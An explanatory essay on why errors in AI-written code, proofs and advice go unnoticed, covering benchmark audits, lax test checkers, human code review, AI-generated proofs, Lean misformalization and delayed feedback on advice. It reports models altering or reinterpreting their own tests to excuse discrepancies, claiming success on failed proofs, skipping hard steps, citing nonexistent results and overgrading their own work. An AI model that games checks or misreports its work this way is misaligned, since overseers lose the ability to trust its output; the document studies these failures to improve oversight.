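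A tester who doesn't know the correct output can still check how outputs relate to one another. Reordering a list should leave its median unchanged, and adding 10 to every number should raise the median by 10. The faulty median function passes both checks, but it fails a third, which is that changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median. The function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so it should return −3 for [−1, −2, −3, −4]. It returns −2, which exposes the bug even if the tester doesn't know that the right answer for the first list was 2.5. The hard part is thinking of the right check, since a tester who ran only the first two would have been falsely reassured.

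A model that tests its own code also has to determine whether the output is correct. Hamdi and colleagues gave models problems from finite element analysis, a method of calculating how structures bend and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. In a second experiment, six models could run, test and revise their programs before submitting them. Of 1,020 runs, 926 ended with a submission, and 249 of those submissions failed the researchers' independent checks.

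In 71 of the 249 failed runs (28.5%), the model's own checks shared an error with its program. Kimi K3, for instance, misunderstood a property of a material when writing its program and made the same mistake when calculating the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests, and would have passed more of the same kind, but it failed four of the five independent checks.

Other weaknesses were more common, and many runs had several. In 73.1% of the failures, the tests left out relevant cases. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3%, the models relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. In 12%, they changed a test or reinterpreted its result to excuse a discrepancy. AI judges assigned these categories, so the percentages are less certain than the 249 failures themselves.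 Three judges agreed completely on 104 cases, and another model decided the other 145.

Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a second model, which could read the task and run the program but not see its source code. With GPT-6 Astra programming and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance that three attempts in a row would all succeed was 88.8%. Alone, the two models reached 68.8% and 79.4%, but this comparison favors the pair because the lone models had to answer in one go without running anything. Six of the pair's 85 submissions were still wrong. A second model might well share some of the first one's misconceptions, but it is less likely to copy the program's mistakes if it hasn't seen the code.

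### Tests that reject right code and tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also fail a correct program. Evidence on both kinds of mistake comes from audits of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. One of the best known, SWE-bench, uses problems that were reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has one set of tests that fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and another that checks that everything else still works. A model is given the problem report and the old code but not the tests, and its change counts as correct if all the tests then pass. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

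OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints, but the tests required a new function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the report, so a model that fixed the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report, such as fixes for two other bugs.

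OpenAI started this audit from problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct code but likely to miss tests that accept wrong code. People seldom investigate code that passes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that a different check found 26 of the same 500 problems where the tests accepted wrong patches (sets of changes to the code).

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and withdrew that advice five months later, in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. A separate audit of every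 task, in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

The engineers and the AI agents differed most over lax tests. These were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents' for only 4.1%. To recognize a lax test, a reviewer has to imagine an incomplete solution that would pass it. The engineers were apparently better at this or more inclined to try.

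By the time of the audit, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at most 70% were sound, so the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests could account for some of these passes and memorization for others. On the older benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned the setting the tests required.

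Zhang and colleagues audited the official checkers of six benchmarks for lax tests, mostly by damaging correct solutions and seeing whether the checkers rejected them. For DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, they removed one block of changes at a time from a correct patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. Some of the missing blocks may have made little difference to users, but Zhang and colleagues considered DeepSWE's checkers the strongest they examined.

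Checkers for other kinds of work had larger gaps. On τ²-bench, where a model handles requests from airline and bank customers, 33 of 146 tasks had a checker that failed a model for doing nothing but accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a wrong detail. On another 23 tasks, a model could get full marks by doing nothing. In a different benchmark, the checker for a data-processing task compared five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

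The official checkers were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient, while checkers written by AI tended to be too strict. Those generated by Veritas, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A team that replaces its own tests with generated ones may therefore accept fewer bad programs but reject many good ones. It would probably notice the wrongly rejected programs sooner than the wrongly accepted ones, because a programmer whose correct work keeps failing will eventually read the test.

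### What tests leave out

A code change must do more than pass the tests to be accepted into a software project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of projects behind SWE-bench Verified judged whether they would accept AI-written changes. The study used four maintainers from three projects and 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The share ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests*.

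Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them judge changes written by humans and adjusted the AI acceptance rate accordingly. If they accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI ones, for example, the adjusted figure for AI would be 50% (40/80). The estimate of roughly half already includes this adjustment. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would, so the study is better evidence of what the tests miss than of what current models can do.

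Some of the rejections were about code quality, but The Decoder reports that many were for basic functional errors, where the change passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. In other cases the change broke unrelated code. Tests could in principle have caught these failures, but they could not have caught poor quality in the same way, because two programs that behave identically pass the same tests even if one is much harder to read. Suppose a model copies a tax rate into 12 places instead of one. The program works, but a year later the rate changes, a programmer updates only 11 of the copies, and customers start to see a wrong total on one kind of receipt. Whoever investigates will probably blame the programmer who missed the twelfth copy rather than the reviewer who approved all 12.

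Ordinary tests are also weak evidence of security, because they check that a program behaves well on the inputs its designers expect, and attackers look for others. *q* hardly matters if someone is searching for the one input in a billion that works. Suppose an online shop's search page builds a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. The tests search for "lamp" and "chair", and the right products appear. But a visitor who types a fragment of database code may be able to make the page list other customers' addresses. A search for "men's shoes" might give the shop some warning, because the apostrophe can garble the command and cause an error.

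Programmers can write tests for security and for some aspects of maintainability, but only after someone has said what the program needs. *You can't iterate to trustworthy AI code* argues that no specification captures every requirement, and that people usually state the required level of security, speed or reliability only in general terms. On this view, checking real software against its specification is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues had listed writing the code for an experiment as a crisp task, though they also acknowledged that this involves many judgement calls. Both descriptions can be accurate, because checking whether a program passes a given set of tests is crisp, while deciding whether those were the right tests is often fuzzy.

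### Can people find what the tests missed?

Code review is supposed to catch errors that tests miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how 36 people checked an AI coding agent's work on six short Python tasks each. By design, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but was wrong. The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality.

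In one task, a program that had to add up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this defect. Testing a charge of 40 with a refund of 40 would, because the balance should be 0 and the program gives 40.

Excluding one task that lacked usable data, there were 71 cases with a silent defect. The table shows how far participants got along the main route to correcting the defect.

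| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code passed the automatic checks | 71 |
| The participant did some further checking | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects by other routes, which left 43 of 71 (61%) in the final code. They relied on the automatic checks alone in only six participant-task pairs, so laziness explains little of this. The most common reason defects survived was that participants' checks were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had the evidence on their screens and didn't see what it meant.

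Participants were usually confident in the solutions whose defects they missed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%). Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

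The 61% is also a poor estimate of what professional reviewers would miss. Most participants described themselves as intermediate programmers, and the advanced ones corrected 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. The correction rate also varied by defect, from 75% in the billing task to 8% in the hardest task. Professionals know their own systems better, but they review far longer programs and, as Murphy-Hill found, struggle with the volume.

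### Which errors surface later

Heavy use soon exposes even a rare bug if it crashes the program, but a bug that only makes results wrong stays hidden until someone recognizes a wrong result. Suppose people use a program 10,000 times a day and one use in a thousand produces a slightly wrong number. If users check one result in 10,000 by hand, they will take about 1,000 days on average to find the error. The chance that they find it within a month is about 3%, close to the value of *d* for strategic advice in the earlier examples.

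The median function could stay wrong for a long time. It may give a wrong answer for nearly half of the lists it receives, but 3 looks as plausible as 2.5, and few people work out a median by hand when they have a program for it. Customers would probably notice the refund bug within weeks, because they know they returned something and want their money back. If the program had subtracted each refund twice, customers would have gained and far fewer would have complained, so the shop would have had to find the error in its own accounts.

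How quickly people notice an engineering error depends on its size. An engineer will probably notice if a program overstates a beam's strength a hundredfold, but the safety margin may hide a 5% overstatement for the life of the building. A security hole can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, and even then the owner may not find out, because a thief who copies data leaves the original in place. Code that is hard to maintain makes later changes slower and more likely to go wrong, which is easy to notice but hard to trace to one approval.

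Errors in research code can last especially long when they produce welcome results. *You can't iterate to trustworthy AI code* gives the example of an experiment comparing training techniques, in which a bug in the scoring code makes some look better than they are. The automatic tests pass because they only check that data flows through the program properly. Researchers would have reason to look for the bug if it made a favoured technique look bad, but when it makes the technique look good, they are more likely to publish the result, and other researchers may then build on it.

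## When does a wrong proof go unnoticed?

Mathematicians call several kinds of text a "proof", and mistakes are much easier to find in some kinds than in others. A formal proof gives every step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each one follows. An ordinary proof, the kind that journals publish, leaves out whatever the author expects a trained reader to fill in. A proof sketch gives only the results to combine and a rough reason why they should fit together.

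People have to find the mistakes in written proofs and sketches themselves, and they often miss them. The public expects referees to establish that a proof is correct, but according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long.

### Why a sketch is hard to refute

Suppose a proof involves an infinite grid of numbers, and its author knows the total when adding row by row but needs the total when adding column by column. A careless author might state as a lemma that the order never matters. One grid is enough to refute this lemma. Its first row is 1, −1, 0, 0, …, its second row is 0, 1, −1, 0, …, and each later row is shifted one more place to the right. Every row adds up to 0, so the total by rows is 0. The first column adds up to 1 and every other column to 0, so the total by columns is 1.

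If the author instead writes that the order can change "by a standard argument", the same grid doesn't refute the claim. The author can reply that the standard argument covers only grids whose entries still have a finite total when every minus sign becomes a plus, and that theorem is true. If a reader then asks whether the grid in this proof meets that condition, the author may answer that it does after a routine adjustment, or that a slightly different theorem applies. Each answer can be sincere, but no claim is definite enough to have a counterexample until the author commits to a particular theorem and a particular grid.

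Specialists regularly explain ideas to one another in sketches that replace a step with a phrase like "by a standard argument", and often the missing argument is standard. But the phrase looks the same when the argument isn't standard, and an overseer who approves the sketch has approved a step that nobody has written down.

### Kempe, Voevodsky and Mochizuki

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The hard case was a country with five neighbours that use all four colours between them. Kempe freed a colour for the country in the middle by recolouring the map twice, each time swapping two colours throughout a connected patch. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood produced a map of 25 regions in 1890 on which either swap works alone, but making both leaves two neighbours with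 the same colour. Kempe's argument was precise enough for one map to refute it, and he conceded the error.

The mistake took so long to find partly because the four colour theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976. Nobody could find a map that needed five colours, and nothing that relied on the theorem would fail as the cipher built on a false prime did, so only someone who checked the argument itself could find the mistake.

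In a 2014 essay on why he had turned to proof checkers, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two errors in his own published work. One was in a key lemma of a paper from the early 1990s. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used its results without noticing the error. Voevodsky found it in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material in Princeton and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be repaired, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications, so again no later result had failed and exposed the error.

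The other error, in a paper Voevodsky wrote with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990, lasted even longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the paper's main theorem could not be true, but he did not show which step of the proof was wrong, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. Voevodsky thought mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be right. He spent much of the rest of his career developing foundations for mathematics that suit computer checking.

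The dispute over the abc conjecture began after August 2012, when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved it. The conjecture is, roughly, that when two numbers with no common factor are both divisible by high powers of primes, their sum usually is not. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto, then reported a gap in the proof of an inequality, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. They thought no small change could repair it. When they simplified the setting by treating certain copies of the same object as identical, the inequality gave nothing useful. Mochizuki replied that the copies have to stay distinct, and that Scholze and Stix had therefore refuted an argument he never made. A journal he edits published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision, and many number theorists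 remained unpersuaded.

Heawood showed the flaw in Kempe's argument with a map, which Kempe had to accept as a valid test case. In the abc dispute, the two sides disagree about what the objects in the argument are, so neither has a test case that the other recognizes. Proving the conjecture by a different route wouldn't show whether Mochizuki's argument is valid, just as the truth of the four-colour theorem didn't make Kempe's argument valid. A formal version of the disputed step might settle the question, because its author would have to define the copies and the relations between them before Lean could check it. Mochizuki himself has argued for translating his theory into Lean.

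### Proofs written by AI models

In early 2025, AI models mostly wrote bad proofs for hard problems and presented them as good ones. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. Two experts with experience of olympiad competition graded the proofs for each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 averaged 2 points or fewer. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success. One model, o3-mini, often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial.

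A few months later, in *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) tested GPT-5 on five new conjectures from their own field, combinatorial optimization, and supplied one or two relevant papers with each. GPT-5 got three nearly right, and in one of these it refuted the conjecture the researchers had in mind and proved a different bound. Its proofs for the other two looked convincing at first, and Feldman and Karbasi found deep flaws only when they examined the proofs in detail.

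Even one of the better answers shows that a proof can read smoothly and still leave a lot of work to its reader. GPT-5 appealed to "the standard mask bound", a name that neither researcher recognized, although the bound was correct and familiar. It also used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, without stating or checking that condition. The condition does hold at that point in the proof, but the reader has to work this out. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a mathematical result as a crisp task, yet they cite this experiment as evidence that models produce compelling but false proofs. The two positions are compatible if "proof" means a complete proof, since experts may agree on whether a complete proof is right and still be fooled by an incomplete one.

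Models have since become much better at research mathematics, but some still skip over the hard parts. The First Proof project tests them on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and 30 specialists refereed them. Two or three referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed minor revisions at most, and one of these solutions impressed the referees with a new approach. But referees repeatedly complained that solutions worked through routine parts meticulously and glossed over the most difficult steps. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" without giving them, and some cited papers that did not contain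 the claimed result.

The referees also had to decide how serious each gap was. The organizers told them to call a revision minor in doubtful cases only if they were so confident a specialist could fix the gap that they didn't need to see the correction. The rule is sensible, but referees who follow it must predict whether an argument nobody has written will work. Readers do the same when they accept a step justified only "by a standard argument".

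*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third round, whose results came out in October 2026, the five systems solved 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. Siege, the system that solved three, declined to submit anything on five others, so only two of its submissions fell short. Scores for each problem ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining, so a bad proof could score worse than no proof. Rewarding systems for declining when they can't solve a problem helps with oversight, because nobody can mistake a missing submission for a correct proof.

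Good writing can make a proof harder to check. When human authors struggle with a step, the text tends to show it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn where to slow down. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) warns that AI polish can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He reports that the catalogue of Erdős problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check them, and several of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to do so. An error in one of these unchecked proofs may go unnoticed until somebody needs the result.

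### Reviewers who find nothing

AI models can also review proofs, but at first their scores were much too high. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a correct solution and had it grade the olympiad proofs. It gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave the same proofs an average of 0.9.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 48 solutions with planted errors to test grading on the same six problems. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 with the experts, even when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Reviewers of new research never have these aids, and without them the best model reached 0.53.

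In one comparison of four models that had the aids, three overgraded by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7, and the fourth undergraded by 0.6. These four are weaker than the models that wrote the big proofs of November 2026, and planted errors may differ from natural ones, so the newest models may well do better on real proofs. Human grading is not fully reliable either, since the two experts gave exactly the same grade to only 58% of the solutions.

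A reviewer can also try to refute a proof instead of grading it. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design incentives against grade inflation at universities, using three different methods. In one, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute each claim. Codex's objections and some simulations led Koren to withdraw or weaken three claims, including one that the scheme's payments would balance, which is impossible for any smooth scheme of that kind. Codex also raised false alarms, so Koren had to check every objection by hand. The result that looked most finished came from a single pass by Claude, with no second model and no numerical checks. Koren tested only one problem, and one person judged the objections, so the test doesn't establish how often such reviews succeed.

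Koren also points out that a reviewer's failure to find an error in a claim doesn't certify it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 100 proofs are wrong, and a reviewer finds the error in 60% of the wrong ones and never objects to a right one. The reviewer approves 50 right proofs and 20 wrong ones, so about 29% of the approved proofs are wrong. A second reviewer who is equally good but makes independent mistakes would leave 8 wrong proofs among 58, or about 14%. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 29%, much as tests based on the same misconception as the program add nothing.

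Comparing results with known answers can catch mistakes that reviewers would miss. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of working with Claude on problems about counting and games. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose only training in mathematics was a university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems, ran the code and demanded checks. Subtly wrong steps looked exactly like correct ones. A sign error spoiled two days of output and was identified only when the discrepancy turned out to be exactly twice a known term. In another case, a quantity from the game Chomp took the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which suggested that the next would be 11, but it was 12. Padhi complains that Claude reported patterns with five confirmed values as confidently as identities it had verified algebraically.

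Claude would also sometimes propose a route, meet an obstacle, and then propose another route that contained the same obstacle in different notation. Padhi broke these loops by asking what would show that the new route was wrong. When there was no answer, the route was almost always an old one restated.

Padhi catalogues errors and remarks that comparison with an independently known quantity, not inspection, exposed every one of them. A trained combinatorialist might have caught some by reading, though. The catalogue also can't include errors for which Padhi had no known answer to compare.

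### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even when Lean accepts a proof, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended.

Suppose someone wants to check a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. They move everything to one side and write this in Lean:

```
∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a^3 + b^3 - c^3 ≠ 0
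```

The formal statement reads as "for all positive natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, *a*³ + *b*³ − *c*³ is not 0", which looks right but is false in Lean. The symbol ℕ restricts the values to the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the expression becomes 1 + 1 − 8, which is also 0 in Lean. A model could submit these three numbers as a disproof, and Lean would be right to accept it. Writing *a*³ + *b*³ ≠ *c*³, or using integers, fixes the problem.

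Nobody would believe that this refutes Fermat's Last Theorem, but an easy proof or disproof of an unfamiliar conjecture might be mistaken for a discovery. Something like this happened in late November 2025, when the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, on problem 124 in Bloom's catalogue. Within hours Aristotle had produced a proof that Lean accepted, and people announced that AI had solved a problem open for nearly 30 years.

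The problem starts with a set of whole numbers *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these bases, the problem is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. When Erdős and three co-authors posed the problem in 1996, they excluded the zeroth power, which is 1 for every base, and required that the bases have no common factor. Later statements of the problem allowed the 1s, and Aristotle proved a version that allowed them.

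Allowing the 1s makes the problem easy. In order of size, the available powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The three 1s can make every number up to 3. Including the 3 extends this to 6, and including the 4 extends it to 10. No gap appears as long as the terms before each new term *x* add up to at least *x* − 1. For each base *d*, the powers below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Over all the bases, the total is at least (*x* − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(*d* − 1). That sum is at least 1, so the total is at least *x* − 1.

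Without the 1s, the total for the bases 3, 4 and 7 is smaller by 3 and this argument fails at the first term. Mathematicians soon pointed out the difference between the versions. The claim was public and the 1996 paper was available for comparison, which helped. Nobody seems to have noticed in the preceding decades that the later version was easy.

### How people audit statements

Mistranslated statements are likely to be overrepresented among the formal conjectures AI models resolve, because mistakes often make a problem easier. Suppose 5% of 1,000 formal conjectures are mistranslated, and a model resolves 80% of those but only 30% of the faithful ones. It resolves 40 mistranslated conjectures and 285 faithful ones, so about 12% of the conjectures it resolves are mistranslated.

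In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) had models try to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which an AI agent had translated into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147. The checking program compared each submission with a separate copy of the statement and its definitions, and rejected any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. These checks stop a model from changing the statement it has to prove or disprove, but they don't detect errors in the original translation.

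Adamczewski used the translations without further review and thinks it likely that some are wrong. A second checking program rejected Claude's submissions for five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first program had rejected only because it ran out of resources, which brought the score to 144. The earlier study that produced the translations offers some reassurance, because a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that its system had reportedly resolved and found no mistranslations. Whole-number sequences are also among the safer subjects, because their definitions are short. In other fields, a statement may rest on a long chain of definitions, and an auditor has to read all of them.

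Besides reading a statement, an auditor can test it on small numbers, which would have exposed the false version of Fermat's theorem almost at once. For a new definition, the auditor can prove a few facts that ought to follow from it and check that known examples satisfy it. Two people can also translate the same conjecture separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, although both may have misread the original in the same way. For problem 124, comparing the Lean code with the later wording would not have been enough, because the wording had changed since 1996.

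A written proof can also prove a different theorem from the one assigned. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer that first checks whether the theorem in a submission matches the assigned problem, and only then examines the argument.

Errors are more likely to be caught in proofs of famous problems. People had publicly agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before an AI wrote the proof, and they later used software to confirm that the proof established exactly that statement. An obscure conjecture is much less likely to get the same care, particularly if the AI model that proves it also wrote the formal statement.

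## Why is bad advice or strategy seldom traced back to whoever approved it?

The error in a faulty proof stays on the page, so a careful reader can find it decades later. Rereading is much less useful for finding faults in advice. Two shops can follow the same sensible-looking plan, and one may thrive while the other closes. To know whether an overseer should have approved the plan, someone has to find out what happened to the people who followed it and work out what would have happened if they hadn't.

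### A milk seller tries yoghurt

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4. They published some of the conversations in full, including one with a milk seller who had raised prices after a supplier did and then lost some customers. The seller later asked what else would sell well alongside milk. The assistant suggested tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners or other dairy products, and the seller chose dairy. Customers didn't take to the new products, and the seller couldn't find a reliable supplier. When the seller eventually wrote that yoghurt hadn't worked and asked for more ideas, the assistant offered five without asking what had gone wrong. The first was to make cheese, although the seller had already reported trying cheese with little success.

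If a rater had approved the original list of products while the developers were still working on the assistant, it would be surprisingly hard to say whether the rater had made a mistake.

The rater needs only a minute or two to judge the answer, but the seller has to find stock, put it on sale and wait for customers to decide whether to buy it. By then the rater has judged hundreds of other answers. When the yoghurt fails, the advice is only one possible cause. Customers were already leaving because of the price of milk, and that could make even a good idea fail, as could poor yoghurt or a shop that didn't keep it cold enough.

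Nobody knows how the tea or the bread would have sold, either. If they would have lost even more money, dairy was the best choice on the list even though it failed. Economists call what would have happened under a different choice the counterfactual. A programmer can often observe it by running the old and new versions of a program on the same input, but the seller has only one shop and can't repeat the same month with a different product.

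Whoever gave the approval also has to hear about the failure. The seller reported it, but only to the assistant. The rater will go on approving similar lists unless somebody reads the conversation, connects it with the earlier answer and looks up who approved that kind of answer.

In a large company, the executive who approved a strategy may work somewhere else by the time its results arrive.

### How many results does it take?

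One failing test can expose a bug because a correct program never fails a correct test. Good strategies fail often, so one failure says little about whoever approved them. An organisation has to compare success rates over many decisions, and a standard formula gives the number of cases it needs in each of two groups, one with the adviser and one without:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

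Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the adviser makes no difference, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The term in square brackets measures how much luck affects the results. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

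Suppose 50% of a company's projects normally succeed, and a bad adviser lowers this to 45%. The first term is about 7.85, so the company needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 projects in each group. The table gives the number of projects needed for other advisers, and how long it would take to collect them at 20 projects a year in each group.

| Success rate with the adviser (50% without) | Cases needed in each group | Years at 20 cases a year |
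|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55 | 3 |
| 40% | 385 | 19 |
| 45% | 1,560 | 78 |
| 49% | 39,200 | 1,960 |

A disastrous adviser is therefore noticed within a few years, but a moderately bad one can go unnoticed until everyone involved has left. The harm at 45% is not trivial, since the adviser would turn 78 successes into failures over 1,560 projects.

A company that already knew its normal success rate was exactly 50% could detect a five-point difference with about 780 cases and no comparison group. But success rates change with the economy, so an old figure may be off by more than five points.

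Most organisations judge advisers on far fewer results. If two advisers with true success rates of 50% and 45% each handle 20 projects, the worse one will have more successes nearly a third of the time. Training in statistics doesn't necessarily help people sense this. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe an early study in which experienced methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic studies. When they relied on intuition, they chose badly and ignored rules they certainly knew.

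### How a poor judge stays confident

Experience makes some people very good judges. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuition, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree about expert judgment but agreed on when to trust it. The situation has to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the judge needs long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

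A fire commander who thinks a floor is about to collapse usually learns within minutes whether it does. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, and they soon learned from the patient's condition whether they were right. But Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can learn to predict an individual share price from public information, because the price would already reflect any reliable sign.

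Better records could make strategists more skilled if there are reliable signs to learn and they lack only feedback. If nobody can foresee the result, better records will only show that nobody has the skill, which is still worth knowing before paying someone for it.

People can also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. A consultant finds out the same day whether clients liked a presentation, but may never find out whether the strategy in it worked. Kahneman and Klein think this mixture encourages overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of support for their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

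Some feedback is worse than none because the judge's own actions produce it. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) summarizes their 1978 model of how people stay confident in their own poor judgment. The model depends mainly on how often cases would succeed regardless of the judgment, how many the judge selects, and how much being selected helps them succeed.

Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals, and 70 of them would succeed with ordinary support. The committee can't tell good proposals from bad ones and in effect chooses 20 at random, so 14 should succeed. But it also gives every approved project its best staff and a generous budget, which raises the expected number to 16. The members see an 80% success rate and conclude that they choose well. With the same support, about 64 of the 80 rejected projects would have succeeded too, but nobody ran them. Einhorn and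 Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn this kind of overconfidence and keep it.

Their everyday example is a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The better service produces better tips, so his prediction seems to come true. He could test his judgment by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the others well, but if it is good, the test would cost him money. A company faces the same choice, because a fair test of its committee would mean funding some projects that the committee thinks will fail.

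Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and many of his predictions came true because he had spread the disease himself.

People may stay confident in their judgment even when clear figures show that it is poor. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed and tested candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt confident that he knew how well each new candidate would do. So an organisation that traces bad results back to an overseer shouldn't rely on the overseer to recognise that their own judgment is poor.

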